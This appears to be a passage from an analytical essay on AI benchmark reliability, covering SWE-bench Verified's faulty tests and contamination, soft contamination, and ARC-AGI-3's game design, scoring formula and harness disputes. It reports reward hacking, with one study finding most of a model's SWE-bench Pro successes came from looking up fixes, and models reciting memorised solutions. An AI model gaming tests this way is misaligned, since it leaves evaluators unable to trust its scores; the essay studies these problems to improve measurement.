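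OpenAI examined 138 tasks that o3 failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required implementation details that the task never mentioned. One bug report asked for a tool to read certain notes in the code, but the tests accepted only fixes that included a function called `get_annotation`. Other tests checked for changes that the task description didn't ask for.

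The 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, well above Epoch's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. A model that solved all the other tasks and none of these would score 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to measure honest progress.

OpenAI also found that some of the tasks had been in models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, worth about six points on the full set, that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that a later version of the software had added that setting.

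To look for more cases, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns about each task. GPT-5 had the official fix, and a second model checked that its questions had not revealed too much. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from one fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced another task and its fix after receiving only the task's ID. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 also reproduced a fix, so the findings are harder to dismiss as an attack on competitors.

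Flawed tests and memorized answers make each other worse. A test that requires a name the task description never mentions will reject good fixes from a model that hasn't seen the answer, but accept the fix from a model that has memorized it. As models that haven't seen the answers solve more of the sound tasks, more of the remaining differences in score depend on memorization.

OpenAI did not show how much contamination had raised any model's score. It published selected examples, and a model that can recite a fix might have been able to work it out without having memorized it. Knowing the software's release notes is useful to a programmer, so the `edit_only` case is not clearly cheating. OpenAI was still right to drop the benchmark, because the faulty tests alone made small differences between top scores meaningless.

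OpenAI found fewer signs of contamination in the suggested replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and no model that could recite a complete fix. But Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro came from looking up the fix. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis used neither benchmark in its coding index.

A score achieved without gaming can also mean less than it seems to. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of software in SWE-bench Verified to review fixes that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of the fixes.

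### Mistakes in both directions

A reader who relies on these checks will sometimes accuse an honest developer and sometimes trust a gamed score. Suppose gaming has raised the scores of 20 models out of 100 by 12 points and hasn't affected the other 80. The reader tests each model on 120 old and 120 fresh tasks, and suspects any model that scores significantly lower, in the statistical sense, on the fresh ones. If both sets are equally hard, the reader will catch about 12 of the 20 gamed scores and wrongly suspect two of the others. If the fresh tasks are five points harder, the reader will catch about 18 but wrongly suspect 12.

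A reader who looked at only one model and saw it score 11 points lower on the ImageNet replica could easily have falsely accused its developers of tuning it to the original test. Most of the drop came from the choice of photos for the replica.

Gaming can also go undetected by every check described here. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. The copies kept each question's logic but not its text. The model's score rose by about 20 points on both halves, including the one left out of training. Comparing its scores on MuSR and a replica would probably have shown no gap, and a search for memorised text would have found little.

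The training did not help on a related benchmark of detective stories, which suggests that the model had learned to answer MuSR questions rather than to reason better in general. However, Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective stories, so a small improvement might not have shown.

Reworded test questions can end up in training data by accident. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data and found reworded copies of every problem in MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks. They estimated that such copies make up about 4 in 10,000 training items. In a further experiment with copies at that rate, scores on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. None of the usual filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the copies.

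They could do this search only because Olmo 3's developers publish the model's training data. For other models, the best available check is a comparison like the one between ARC-AGI-3 and Witness, although matching the difficulty of two different kinds of test is much harder than matching two sets of the same kind.

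## Building and scoring an interactive test

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can use up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so it isn't penalised for thinking slowly.

The official prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply. Each game has at least six levels, and finishing one opens the next. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player should have learned so far. The 25 public games have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper about an AI agent that plays them.

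In the game cd82, for example, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a pattern shown in the corner. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the bucket by its fourth move, and the key that poured or dipped paint by its sixth. It never connected either action with the pattern in the corner, and it scored 0%.

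### The 2025 preview contest

ARC Prize tried out the format in a 30-day contest in July and August 2025. It published three games and kept three others hidden for scoring. *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that the organisers received 12 entries and tested eight of them on the hidden games.

The winner, StochasticGoose from Tufa Labs, scored 12.58%. It trained a small neural network to predict which moves would change the picture, and tried those more often. This avoided many pointless clicks, but it still finished levels mostly by chance. It made about 256,000 moves and completed 18 levels. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, kept a map of the screens it had seen and dropped moves that did nothing or led in circles. It completed 13 levels and scored 6.71%.

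Fluxonian, an entry that used a language model, completed only five levels but scored 8.04% because it needed far fewer moves. The organisers' results table is ordered by levels completed, which is presumably why Blind Squirrel took second place. With three hidden games, the scores are too imprecise to show much about which program was better. The contest was more useful as a test of the games, and ARC Prize concluded that random search could beat some of them too easily.

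### Rules for designing the games

The foundation then set up its own game studio. Greg Kamradt said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that the foundation had to hire eleven game developers. Each game began as a half-page description, which the whole team could criticise before anyone built the game. The developer then tested a prototype, first on colleagues and then on strangers.

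The design rules ban letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that a model cannot guess a game's aim from what it has read about human culture. The developers also keep the games' working titles secret and publish only four-character codes, because a title could give away the aim.

ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and found that the models still kept mistaking the games for known ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, in which the player has to bring a matching symbol to a target, as a version of Breakout. Knowledge of existing games led the models to waste moves in these runs.

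Each game also has to differ enough from the others that a solution to one does not solve another. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a practical check. If one program can solve two games and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together, the games are probably too similar.

This threshold is lenient. If each game needs a 200-line program, the check raises an alarm only when a single program of 200 lines or fewer solves both. Two games that share 160 of their 200 lines would pass, because a program that solves both would need 240 lines. The check catches near-copies, but a developer could still gain a lot from practising on related games.

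To check that players were unlikely to win by luck, the studio had software play every game at random. Levels after the first had to remain unbeaten in runs of up to a million moves. The studio also mapped the states a player can reach and estimated the chance of winning each level by random play, which was not supposed to exceed 1 in 10,000.

First levels can be easier, since the designers accept that a random player will sometimes complete them. A random player has a 1 in 355 chance of completing the first level of ls20 on each attempt, so it has a 50% chance of doing so within about 246 attempts. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, it would need about 6,900 attempts.

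However, a program like StochasticGoose, which did much better than chance without understanding the games, may solve levels that random moves cannot. The organisers could guard against this by running the best search programs from earlier contests on each new game before accepting it.

### Testing the games on people

About ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. The tests took place in San Francisco in 90-minute sessions. As with ARC-AGI-2, participants received a fixed fee plus $5 for every game they solved. Staff asked them to stop after about 20 minutes on one game and cut them off after 30.

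Like the rule for ARC-AGI-2, this one guards against faulty or ambiguous tasks, but it does not make the games easy for most people. A game that only one person in ten can finish still has a 26% chance of passing a test on ten people. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each public game. All ten testers finished r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. In total, testers finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The share is probably lower for the hidden games, which are harder.

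### From moves to a score

The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the testers who completed it. If an even number of testers completed it, the organisers use the higher of the two middle counts.

With h as the baseline and a as the system's number of moves, *ARC-AGI-3* defines the score for a completed level as

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

An unfinished level scores zero. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. If a game has n levels and the system completes k of them, its score for the game is the smaller of

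(1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

and

(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The overall score is the average over all games. Take a game with five levels, as in the foundation's own examples, and a baseline of 10 moves on each:

| Level | Weight | Moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 69.4% | 1.39 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 25% | 0.75 |
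| 4 | 4 | 40 | 6.25% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | not finished | 0% | 0 |

The last column adds up to 3.39. Dividing by the total weight of 15 gives 22.6%, well below the cap of 10/15, or 66.7%, for completing four levels.

Each part of the formula blocks a different way of collecting points:

| Rule | Shortcut it blocks |
|---|---|
| Squaring the ratio of moves | Trying moves until something works |
| Scoring each level separately | Wasting moves on one level because the game as a whole is under budget |
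| A ceiling on each level's score | Using one bug to lift the score for a whole game |
| More weight for later levels | Collecting points from easy first levels, which luck can win |
| A cap by levels completed | Making up for unsolved levels with very fast play on easy ones |
| An equal share for every game | Earning most of the points in a few long games |

On ka59, Opus 4.7 completed level 1 in 37 moves despite misunderstanding what clicking did, and the same misunderstanding then ruined its play on level 2. The level weights make the first of seven levels worth at most 1/28 of the game's score, so this accidental success earned the model only 2.04%.

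Only moves submitted to the game count toward the score. A system may reason for hours or simulate thousands of possible moves before making one without lowering its score.

The foundation's report gives two different ceilings for a level's score. Its text sets the maximum at 115%, but its formula squares 1.15, which allows 132%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* also gives the limit as "at most 1.15". *VISTA* (2026), a paper about software that lets models play the games from images, gives the official scorer's rule as min(1.15, (h/a)²), which matches the report's text.

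The difference affects how much good play on some levels can make up for poor play on others. A system that reaches the ceiling on the first four of five levels can use up to 19% more moves than the baseline on the last and still score 100% for the game. Under the printed formula, it could use up to 67% more. Either way, ARC Prize's claim that 100% means matching the human baseline on every level is slightly too strong.

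Testing is expensive, so ARC Prize stops a run once the system has used five times the baseline number of moves on one level. The foundation calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level completed that slowly could earn at most 4%. But the system also cannot play the later levels. *VISTA* replaced this limit with 2,000 moves per game and raised the time limit from 12 hours to 48, and its score on the public games rose from 47.3% to 51.7%. A gain of four points would not be negligible, but both limits changed at once, and with only 25 games, chance could have played a part.

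### The change in April 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out on 25 March 2026, the baseline was the second-best tester on each level, and no level could earn more than 100%. According to the *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), ARC Prize switched the baseline to the median and raised the ceiling to 115% on 14 April. ARC Prize also updated 15 of the 25 public games that day, so earlier and later scores on those games may not be strictly comparable.

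ARC Prize gave two reasons, both based on watching people play the public games. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the fewest moves. With the second-best tester as the baseline, such bad luck could be the main influence on a score. The 100% ceiling also meant that a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still finish below 100%.

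Both reasons are sound, and the foundation said the effect was only half a percentage point for people and AI alike. That cannot be true of every model, because the launch scores in the revised report are all 0.5% or lower.

On the hardest levels, the new baseline is often the same as the old one. If only two or three testers complete a level, their median under ARC Prize's rule is the second-best tester's result. Only two or three testers completed the last level in five public games, and the last level has the most weight.

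### Objections to the baseline and the squaring

The choice of baseline can change a score a lot, because the formula squares it. Suppose five testers complete a level in 20, 24, 30, 40 and 60 moves, and a model also needs 60. The model matches the slowest tester, but it scores 11% against the fastest tester, 16% against the second-fastest and 25% against the median. All three baselines are defensible as "human performance".

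The baseline also leaves out everyone who failed. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The first figure means that people have finished every game, while the second measures how efficiently models play. The two are not on the same scale, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned.

In *momom2's shortform*, one critic estimated from the foundation's graphs that an average person would score between 40% and 80%. The published results support this. For five public games that exactly ten people each played, ARC Prize lists how many levels every player completed. The cap based on levels completed would alone have limited their average score to about 67%, and extra moves would have lowered it further. A model that scores 67% on those games has therefore done at least as well as the average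 tester, even though its score appears to be a third short of human level.

The comparison can also favour AI systems. ARC Prize paid its testers for finishing games, not for using few moves, and gave them the same information as the models. Outside developers know the scoring rule and can build their systems around it. The prompt in *VISTA*, for example, instructs the model to finish "with as few game actions as possible". Testers with the same instruction would probably have set a lower baseline.

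momom2 also objected that squaring punishes every performance below the human level so heavily that the score becomes almost a yes-or-no measure. In the worked example, the system completed four of five levels, or 80%. Without squaring its score would have been 34.4%, and with squaring it was 22.6%.

The foundation says it squares the ratio because a simple ratio would give half marks for using twice as many moves as a person, which would separate good play from mediocre play less clearly. Squaring is also a better defence against search. A program that needed eight times the human number of moves on every level would score 12.5% with a simple ratio, about what StochasticGoose scored under the preview's rules, which did not square the ratio. With squaring it would score 1.6%, if the limit on moves let it finish any levels.

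The squaring now makes little difference for strong models. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even in games it solved, but found that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as people. With one harness, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of the levels. The objection applies more to weaker models, because the score can hide their slow progress.

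### What the launch scores could not show

The launch scores illustrate this problem. The revised version of *ARC-AGI-3* lists four models, tested on the semi-private games:

| Model | Score at launch |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| xAI's Grok 4.20 | 0.10% |

Very different models could score about 0.5%. If every game had six levels, the first would be worth 1/21, or 4.8%, of each game's score. A model that completed the first level of all 55 games with three times the human number of moves would score 0.53%. A model that matched the human number of moves on the first level of six games, and completed nothing else, would score 0.52%. The first model can learn something in every game, though slowly, while the second fails completely in most of them. Organisers could show this difference by publishing the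 share of levels completed next to each score.

Low scores also made the test look more durable than it was. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for ARC-AGI-3, told Push to Talk that only a system built on "a completely new paradigm" would master it, and that no large laboratory would do so by using more money and computing power. With a favourable harness, GPT-6 Astra nearly mastered it within six months.

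## Choosing the software that surrounds the model

A language model keeps no memory between requests. Before each move in a game, the harness has to send it everything it should know about the game so far. This hardly matters for a grid puzzle, because ARC Prize puts the whole puzzle into a request and the model replies with an answer. An ARC-AGI-3 game can take hundreds of moves, so the harness determines how much information about the earlier moves the model can use.

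Suppose a model works out a game's rules correctly 98% of the time. If it does this once and keeps the result, it has a 98% chance of playing the whole game by the right rules. If it has to work them out again before each of 100 moves, its chance of getting them right every time is 0.98^100, or about 13%. A player can recover from some mistakes, but a harness that loses what the model has worked out does far more damage in a long game than in a short one.

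### ARC Prize's launch rule

At launch, the official leaderboard gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. The foundation described this as testing without a harness, though software still had to send the screens and store the replies. Each model's full reply, including any notes to itself, went into the next request.

*ARC-AGI-3* gives two main reasons for the rule. The foundation wanted to compare all companies' models under the same conditions and to measure the model's intelligence without adding that of the people who build software for these particular games. It compared the model to a person who walks into the foundation's testing centre without having heard of ARC-AGI-3. The comparison is a good argument against giving a model hints, but a poor one for making it forget its thoughts, because the person remembers what they were thinking one move ago.

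The rule was also less strict than it looks because, as the foundation acknowledged, a company can run tools behind its own interface, where the organisers cannot see them. Around the time it tested Claude Opus 4.8, ARC Prize also reworded the prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward, so scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

Developers who build harnesses can report their own scores on the public games on a separate community leaderboard. Entries must be general-purpose and reproducible, but the foundation reviews them only lightly and warns against treating the scores as evidence of progress towards AGI. In May 2026 the foundation submitted its own entry, which used the agent software OpenClaw with memory and the ability to run code. ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* reports that the entry scored 5.2% and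 cost $2,912. Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the same games under official conditions. The two results may come from different models, but they suggest that memory and tools alone were not enough for a high score at the time.

The foundation expects the best harness ideas to become part of commercial models. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, began as an outside technique, and OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model. A rule against harnesses therefore excludes some methods only until a company moves them behind its own interface.

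### Harnesses built for known games

Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tried the harnesses on the whole public set. One of them, the Duke harness, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game tr87 from 0% to 97.1%. On bp35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

The foundation concluded that a harness's success on games its builders know does not carry over to other games. The blog Noqta took the same figures to mean that gains from this kind of tuning "do not generalise at all". But the three games the researchers had worked with did not include tr87 or bp35, so the harness apparently helped a great deal on one unfamiliar game (tr87) and not at all on another (bp35). Bp35 was also unusually hard, since only two of 14 human testers finished it.

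The experiment shows that Opus 4.6 could read the screens well enough to play, because it could not otherwise have scored 97.1% on any game. It also shows that the benefit of a harness can vary enormously between games, so a developer who reports results on a few chosen games can easily mislead readers.

On games that the developer has seen, a harness can get a perfect score with no reasoning at all. The foundation's replay program scored 100% on the public set by playing back recordings, but it would fail on any game it had no recording for. Readers therefore have to look at how a system got its public score.

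Most high public scores come from real attempts to play the games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness called Schema. It has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. They reported 98.98% with two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Together with OpenAI's own measurements, this gives three results for Sol on the same 25 public games:

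| Harness | Score of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's harness, which keeps reasoning and summarises old context | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

Part of Schema's advantage comes from reruns. Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model or setting to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the higher score. If a system has an 80% chance of mastering each game on any one attempt, rerunning its failures once raises the expected share of games mastered to 96%, even if the second attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. In a contest with hidden games, developers cannot use the system's scores to choose which games to repeat.

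NVIDIA has made a similar claim. SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch story, reports that NVIDIA researchers reached 100% with Claude Opus 5 in a custom harness that managed the model's memory and supervised its work, compared with 30% without the harness. The 30% matches Opus 5's official score on the hidden games, but ARC Prize lists no official score of 100% for that model. NVIDIA probably got its 100% on the public games, in which case the comparison mixes two sets of games and is weak evidence of how much the harness added.

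Claims like these are good evidence that a current model can master such games with the right support, but weak evidence about new games, because the developers could study the public ones and adjust the harness until it worked. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize verifies an outside system only if its public and hidden scores are within 15 points. Schema would therefore need about 84% on the hidden games to confirm its best public score.

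Contest entries show that harnesses designed for ARC-AGI-3 can work on games their developers have never seen. Frieder ran an open model inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, and scored 75.56% on the contest's live leaderboard without training the model on the test games. The foundation was too pessimistic about whether such gains carry over to unseen games. But it had good reason to keep these systems off the official leaderboard, because Frieder designed the system knowing what kind of game it would face.

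### OpenAI's objection

GPT-5.5 had scored 0.4% on the hidden games, and in July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol set a record of 7.8%. About two weeks later, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.2%. Five days after that, on 29 July, OpenAI published its objection to the official harness.

OpenAI said it had been puzzled, because Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. When its researchers read Sol's attempts at ARC-AGI-3, they blamed two features of the harness. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and the brief accompanying notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to interpret the game from scratch each time.

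The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell this leaves room for at most about 42 screens. Some games run for hundreds of screens. A model would lose anything important it had learned early on and not copied into its notes.

OpenAI's alternative kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and used compaction, in which a summary replaces the older part of a long conversation. OpenAI said it trains its models to work this way and uses the same settings in ChatGPT and Codex. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it produced about one-sixth as much text. OpenAI also estimated from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%, so Sol was much closer to ordinary human play than its official score indicated.

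The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score was for the public games and Opus 5's was for the hidden ones. Under the official harness, Sol's score on the hidden games was 58% of its score on the public games. If the same ratio held with OpenAI's settings, Sol would have scored about 22% on the hidden games, still behind Opus 5. This is a rough estimate, and Opus 5 might also have done better with settings Anthropic had chosen.

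ARC Prize replied that it avoids settings specific to one provider so that its comparisons are fair. But The Decoder notes that ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, it used the same method for both companies but did not give their models the same opportunities.

Chollet then ruled out harnesses that were "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contained knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings if nobody had developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every paying user could switch them on. He accepted that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but thought this tolerable if ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost.

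This line clearly excludes Schema and the replay program and allows compaction. Coding agents such as Codex or Claude Code are harder to place. They are general products that anyone can buy, but according to Noqta, ARC Prize holds that the main leaderboard should compare models and their reasoning settings, not agents. To exclude them, the foundation therefore needs its rule against tools as well as Chollet's distinction. One argument for this rule is that the foundation's human testers couldn't write and run code either.

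### The Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and keeps only the model's own notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own features for managing long conversations. For Astra, these were the two features OpenAI had asked for in July.

ARC Prize reported these scores on the 55 semi-private games, with costs given here to the nearest $1,000:

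| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

How much the model reasons heavily affects its score with the Standard harness but hardly affects it with the adapter. The adapter was also cheaper at every level. In games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same level, it used 49% less text with the adapter.

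The foundation argues that the two harnesses measure different things. The adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its maker designed for it, which is what a customer usually wants to know. The Standard harness shows how well models do with the same minimal support, and the foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. This harness also tests how well a model decides what to write down. Astra developed a shorthand for its notes, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west".

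By December, three companies had models close to a perfect score with the adapter. Faisal reports the Standard scores in this table, and the other column matches ARC Prize's own list of results:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's list does not label the harness, but Fable's 97.7% presumably came from the adapter, since its Standard score was 81.2%.

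The choice of harness changes which model leads, with GPT-6.2 Astra ahead on the adapter and Fable 5.2 ahead on the Standard harness. Either lead could be due to chance. The adapter scores are too close to separate the models, and Fable's 11-point Standard lead would be only about 1.3 standard errors if each game were scored as just a win or a loss. Gemini 4 Argon's much lower Standard score is harder to explain by chance.

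ARC-AGI-3 still separates weaker models. In ARC Prize's list, Claude Sonnet 5.5 has 72.4%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 35%, Grok 4.7 10% and Claude Haiku 5.5 2.8%. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. But readers cannot tell whether two of these models took the same test unless the harness is listed next to each score.

### A handicap removed, or a test set-up that companies can tune

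Astra's results could mean that the adapter removed a handicap the Standard harness imposed on a capable model, or that it gave companies a part of the test they can adjust until their scores rise.

Most of the evidence favours the first explanation. OpenAI already used retained reasoning and compaction in products unrelated to coloured grids, and neither feature includes instructions on how to play. People who take the test also remember their reasoning between moves. The savings in text and money also fit, because a model that retains its conclusions does not have to work them out again. But these savings are not proof, since a harness full of hints would also save text.

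Astra's scores without reasoning complicate the explanation. In the Standard harness, it scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off and only 17.5% at low effort. A likely cause is that a model without hidden reasoning reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, whereas at low effort some of the reasoning is hidden and then discarded. This supports OpenAI's complaint. But with reasoning switched off there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, and the adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points. Compaction, or some other difference in how the adapter handles the conversation, must therefore have a large effect. ARC Prize could identify which features matter by switching them on one at a time.

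The case for the second explanation is that a company can run compaction on its own servers and train its models to summarise exactly the kind of game history that ARC-AGI-3 produces, without outsiders being able to check. It could describe this as a general feature available to all customers, which would put it on the permitted side of Chollet's line. There is no direct evidence that any company has done this. The adapter added about 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, 16 for Fable 5.2 and 48 for Gemini 4 Argon, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much of each gain came from ordinary memory and how much from preparation for these games.

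Models with published weights would allow a better test. ARC Prize could run one on its own machines, where it can read all of the model's reasoning, and write its own software to keep and summarise that reasoning. If the model gained about as much as the commercial ones, companies' private tuning would be unlikely to explain the gains. For closed models, ARC Prize could run the same adapter on a different hidden benchmark that also takes hundreds of steps, where a general memory feature should help too.

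Even if the handicap was real, the harness does not explain most of Astra's improvement over earlier models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the standard set-up. But the headline overstates the harness's role, because Astra was far better than Sol with either kind of harness. Under the shared, minimal conditions, the record for an OpenAI model rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in less than two months. With similar memory features, Sol had scored 38.3% on the public games and Astra scored 99.9% on the hidden ones.

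Companies have an incentive to quote the higher score. The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score without mentioning the harness. ARC Prize cannot control how companies advertise, but it could require anyone who displays its Verified badge to name the harness and give the Standard score alongside. It could also publish every combination of settings it tried, and accept a memory feature only if the company had documented it and offered it to customers before the test began. A company would then find it harder to build a feature for the benchmark and call it a general one.

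## Whether interactive environments resist gaming better than fixed tests

ARC Prize moved from puzzles to games partly because it believed that training on similar puzzles had weakened its fixed tests. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) similarly argues that fixed tests in general become more vulnerable to contamination and overfitting as models and their training data grow. The case for interactive tests rests on four premises: there is no answer key to memorise, the system has to gather its own information, the score can penalise brute force, and people can inspect the play move by move.

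### Memorising moves instead of answers

A model can solve a fixed puzzle without reasoning if it has stored the answer. In a game, the right move depends on the current screen, so a single stored answer is not enough. But if the game always responds to the same moves in the same way, a model can win by replaying the moves from a recorded win.

Researchers met this problem years ago with the Arcade Learning Environment, a set of Atari 2600 games used to test learning programs. The games were originally deterministic, so a program called the Brute could do well by remembering sequences of moves that had scored well. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) cites an earlier comparison in which the Brute beat the best learning program of its time on 45 of 55 games. In the paper's own tests, the Brute averaged 6,909 points on Asterix, against 3,501 for DQN, a neural network that learned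 from the screen, but it lost badly to DQN on Beam Rider. The remedy was "sticky actions", which make the game occasionally repeat the player's last move instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute failed once the games had small random disturbances like these. If a game disturbs each move with a probability of 5%, a recording of 100 moves has a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of running undisturbed.

ARC-AGI-3's games are deterministic, so replaying the moves from a recorded win will win again. The developers check each game this way, and a replay program used the same method to score 100% on the public games. Only secrecy protects the hidden games from being beaten this way. Adding random disturbances would make a leaked recording much less useful, but the number of moves a player needs would then depend partly on luck, so the organisers would need more human testers to set a reliable baseline.

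Interaction limits how much of a test can leak. When ARC Prize sends a grid puzzle to a company's model, the company's servers receive the whole puzzle. In a game, they receive only the screens the model reaches, and the model must finish level 1 to see level 2. While models scored below 1%, hardly any of the later levels could leak. This protection disappears as models improve. During GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect runs on the 55 semi-private games, OpenAI's servers received almost every level, along with the winning moves.

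*Continual-ARC* (2026) offers a rare direct comparison of the two formats. It let one model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, build up experience on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and ARC-AGI-3 games, and compared it with a version whose memory the researchers kept wiping. Experience cut the model's spending by 37% on puzzles like those it had already met and by 13% on games it had already met. It did not reduce spending on new tasks in either format. This supports the view that past games are harder to reuse than past puzzles. But the researchers tried only lightweight methods on these two benchmarks, with a few runs of each. Keeping notes is also not the same as training a model on the tasks, and a model may learn less from games because it plays them badly.

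### Bringing the information along

A fixed puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it, but a player in an unexplained game has to find out what each move does and what counts as winning. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the difficulty comes from this, using 70 new games that display a short string of text and don't explain the rules or the goal. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of them. It won 69 when it was also given a brief description of each game's rules, without any advice on strategy.

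A few sentences about each game raised the win rate from 26% to 99%, so discovering how each game worked was nearly the whole challenge, as the researchers intended. A leak of that information would therefore be very valuable. A model could also get much of it legitimately, by practising on so many games that a new one rarely has an unfamiliar rule.

Earlier work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, shows that interaction does not prevent overfitting. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained programs on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. Programs trained on 16,000 levels still did noticeably worse on new ones. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to the 16 games of the Procgen collection. Programs needed to train on as many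 as 10,000 levels before they played new levels as well as familiar ones.

Cobbe and colleagues also trained programs on levels that always came in the same order, much as in an Atari game. The programs became competent at the first several levels, which looked like progress. Shuffling the levels revealed that the programs had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

The study used small neural networks trained from scratch, so its numbers do not carry over to today's models. Its larger networks generalised better from the same number of levels. The gap closed once the training levels were varied enough, which is more worrying for benchmark builders. A developer who trains a model on thousands of generated look-alike games is relying on this effect. The effect is harder to achieve on ARC-AGI-3, because its hidden games have different rules from the public ones, while Procgen's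 new levels came from the same generator as the old ones.

### What a charge on moves leaves out

Scoring by the number of moves penalises blind search, but it counts only the moves made during the test. A system can practise beforehand without penalty, and that practice reduces the number of moves it needs in the test.

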